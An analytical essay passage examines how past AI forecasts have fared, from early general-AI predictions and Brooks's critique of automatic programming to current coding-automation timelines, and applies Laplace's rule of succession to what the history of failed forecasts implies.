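AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a subtler fault in the comparison with failed predictions, which is that short-range predictions fail first. Suppose that equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2011, all three sets of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two sets of twenty-year predictions and one set of thirty-year predictions. Ten-year predictions are therefore half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. So if the failed predictions in a database have the same mix of time ranges as all of its predictions, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

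AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar spreads. This counts somewhat against the forecasters, since people who learn over time might be expected to change their estimates. The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic. All six gave a time shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The blog Cold Takes, which looked for systematic evidence on past futurists, also reports that their track record is hard to judge. The surviving forecasts are enough to show that people have named very different dates for general AI with little to support them.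 But the typical forecast was that it would take a few decades, not the few years in Tornhill's version.

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation has held up better than their statistics. Drawing on research into expert judgement, they say that people predict much better when they soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts general AI in twenty years gets almost no feedback along the way. They also distinguish "grind", which is progress from steady work and money, from progress that needs new insights. People can predict grind fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict when a new insight will come.

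### Programming without programmers

Forecasts about programming are a closer comparison than forecasts about general intelligence. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, a well-known essay on software engineering, says that people had been anticipating "automatic programming" for almost forty years, meaning that a machine would write the program from a statement of the problem. He quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who thought the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was then available.

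In Parnas's view, the forecasts kept coming true without making programmers unnecessary. Once compilers could turn a programmer's formulas into processor instructions, machines wrote nearly all of those instructions. People then wrote much larger programs, and they still had to decide what those programs should do.

Brooks explains this by dividing the difficulties of software into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as an awkward language or a slow computer. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself, which somebody has to turn into a precise structure of data, rules and connections. If a share *a* of all the work is accidental, a tool that removes every accidental difficulty multiplies productivity by

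1 / (1 − a)

If *a* is one half, the best possible tool doubles productivity. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that it was, writing that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." He therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

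Many contextual decisions are essential in Brooks's sense. He writes that software has to conform to institutions and other systems that people designed in arbitrary ways. A payment provider's treatment of repeated order numbers is one example. He adds that successful software always has to change, and that clients can't fully say what they want until they have tried a version of it. The essay also contains some of the sceptic's other premises. Brooks writes that to build an expert system that gives advice on programming, developers would first have to find experts "who know why they do things" and then extract what they know. He also points out that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and that producing the specification is the hardest part.

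Brooks's argument is weaker against coding agents than it was against the tools of 1986. In his formula, a tool helps people express a design but leaves the designing to them. An agent that reads a repository, chooses a data structure and tries out two approaches is doing some of the essential work. His point about clients still holds, but it also applies to human experts, and an agent that builds five prototypes in a day could help a client work out what she wants sooner.

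Brooks was also more hopeful about expert systems than people tend to remember. He thought that the gap between the best and the average practice might be wider in software than in any other branch of engineering, and that expert systems could help by passing on the experience of the best programmers. A model that did this would write better code than most professionals, but not better than the people it learned from.

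### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have also predicted some advances too late. Asterisk's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' forecasts from a 2016 survey with AI's later progress. The researchers expected AI to write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, by 2026, but it did so in 2021. In 2022, four years earlier than they expected, AI gave good answers to questions with no definite correct answer. The researchers were too optimistic about some physical tasks and games. They expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still couldn't when the essay appeared, nor could it beat the best Angry Birds players.

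The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. It reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that results on recent benchmarks suggest its median expert also substantially underestimates progress.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has analysed 152 of its AI questions whose answers are now known, according to a post published by Open Philanthropy. The site's forecasts on AI did significantly better than chance, but worse than its forecasts on other subjects.

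Some forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, but that is only weak evidence about how soon it will design software well. Those forecasts were about answering questions and writing functionally correct code. A program that sorts a list, for example, only has to work; it doesn't have to fit into an existing project.

### How much code AI writes

The best-known recent claim about code concerned how much of it AI would write. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve.

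Amodei's forecast was much too early for the industry as a whole. At the end of the twelve months, agents were opening only about one in six pull requests on GitHub. That count excludes code that people wrote with AI help and submitted themselves, so the real share was higher, but not close to all code. His forecast was more accurate for his own company. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That figure is self-reported, and Anthropic sells Claude.

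Amodei's forecast was in the right direction but too early, as could be said of many forecasts of automatic programming. Even if it had come true on time, it would have been little evidence of how good the code was. Amodei said at the same time that programmers would still have to specify the overall design and judge whether it was secure. A programmer who writes a tenth of the lines but makes all of those decisions may largely determine the code's quality.

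An agent's share of the lines in a program can even rise because its code is worse. Suppose a person and an agent each write 1,000 lines of a 2,000-line program. If the agent had taken 2,000 lines to do the same work, its share would have been 67 per cent instead of 50.

### Current forecasts

AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts about coding. They estimate when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which it could replace a company's entire coding staff. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August 2026, the project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

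The simplest of its methods starts with uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2 times, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and expects an Automated Coder when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028, counting from August 2026.

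Both inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 times in an April 2026 survey, but a METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because of who took part. If the true uplift is 1.2 times, the same calculation gives about May 2029. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, it gives early 2030.

AI Futures Project also grades the predictions in *AI 2027*. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In August, the project estimated 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. The scenario has started better than most forecasts of the 1960s did, although the forecasters did the grading themselves and the dates of the most dramatic predictions haven't arrived. They also count some misses, such as the prediction that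 China would merge its AI projects by the middle of 2026, which they saw no sign of.

Lifland makes an adjustment that resembles the sceptic's argument. In the project's model, progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. He suspects that modelling data separately would push the forecast later, at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowers the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent, partly because the model may have left something out.

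Broader forecasts give a wider range of dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80 per cent chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. The panel's date in the table is conditional on that happening. AI Impacts' figures come from a survey it ran in 2023.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Median date |
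|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | spring 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* | spring 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
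| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation completely | 2116 |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The last two rows come from the same survey and describe milestones that sound almost equivalent, but their medians are 69 years apart. AI Futures Project's dates also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government slowing AI down would not prove the forecasts wrong.

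These dates are at most indirect evidence about when, or whether, AI will write better code than experts, because none of the milestones is superhuman code quality. The Automated Coder is a productivity milestone, and general AI in the institute's sense would have to beat most professional programmers, but not the best.

### What past errors imply

One way to turn a history of failure into a probability is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value of that chance was equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is

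1 / (n + 2)

and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

m / (n + m + 1)

If general AI hasn't arrived in the roughly 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, the rule gives it a 1/72 (1.4 per cent) chance of arriving next year and a 10/81 (about 12 per cent) chance of arriving in the next ten years. Both figures are far below most current forecasts, and they seem a reasonable basis for Tornhill's discount.

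But the answer depends heavily on when the count begins. If the real attempt started in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by a wide margin, there have been 14 years without success, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/25, or 40 per cent. For AI that writes better code than experts, the count could start in 2021, when the first widely used coding models appeared, which gives 10/16, or about 63 per cent.

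The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Switching from years to months barely changes the ten-year figure, which rises from 12.3 to 12.5 per cent. The figure changes much more if a trial is a unit of effort, such as a year's work by one researcher. Suppose the amount of research has doubled every decade since 1956, so that the seven decades contain 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 units, or 127 in total. If the doubling continues, the next decade will contain 128. When each of these units is divided into many small trials, the rule gives about 128 / (127 + 128), or 50 per cent.

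The rule's starting assumption is also strange. With no failures yet, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. Someone who applied it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have been more optimistic than Simon. Starting with a lower chance can fix this. If the first year's chance is 1 per cent instead of 50, the chance of success in the ten years after 70 years of failure falls from 12 to about 6 per cent. But choosing the starting chance requires a judgement about how hard the problem is, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

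All of these versions also leave out what happened in between, so a year in which AI learned to pass most programming tests counts the same as a year in which nothing worked. That is reasonable for a lottery, but not for a skill whose progress researchers can observe.

A long record of premature dates is a reason to give little weight to the next confident date, but not to put the probability of success below what measured progress and the arguments about training support. The failed forecasts are mainly evidence about the forecasters. If a man predicts rain every morning and is usually wrong, his forecast is worthless, but it doesn't make rain less likely.

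Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the most substantial early critic of AI, was right for a different reason. He examined how the methods of the 1960s worked, and Muehlhauser, who had expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 report unconvincing, judged it largely correct about why those methods would fail. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" couldn't do something when he meant a computer programmed with those methods, and that broader claim has held up much less well. The sceptic's six steps are the same type of argument. They could be right about present training methods and stop applying when developers find a better signal.

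The conclusion also depends on which past forecasts are used for comparison. In chess, a narrow skill with a clear measure of success, Simon was right about the outcome but thirty years too early. The record on automatic programming suggests that tools will take over writing the code while people keep making the decisions. The record on general AI suggests that no predicted date should be trusted. Writing better code than an expert resembles all three, because parts of the task are easy to measure and other parts depend on knowing what a company will want.

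The old forecasts do support caution about inferring broad ability from success at a narrow task. Many of the first AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Chess programs became superhuman but couldn't do much else. A 1982 article in *Fortune* used the term "first-step fallacy" for the wider habit of seeing a program handle an easy problem and concluding that a useful thinking machine is on its way. Someone who expects AI to design large systems well because it wins programming contests may be making the same mistake. Most models' scores dropped when FrontierCode moved to larger tasks, which is a small warning against that inference.

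Armstrong and Sotala's point about feedback suggests being more cautious about forecasts that take longer to check. A person who predicts that maintainers will prefer AI patches to expert ones by 2028 can run a blind comparison every few months and correct the date. Forecasts about the speed of code or its resistance to known attacks are just as easy to check. But a person who predicts that AI will make better decisions about what a product will need in ten years has to wait about as long for an answer as Simon did with his chess forecast.
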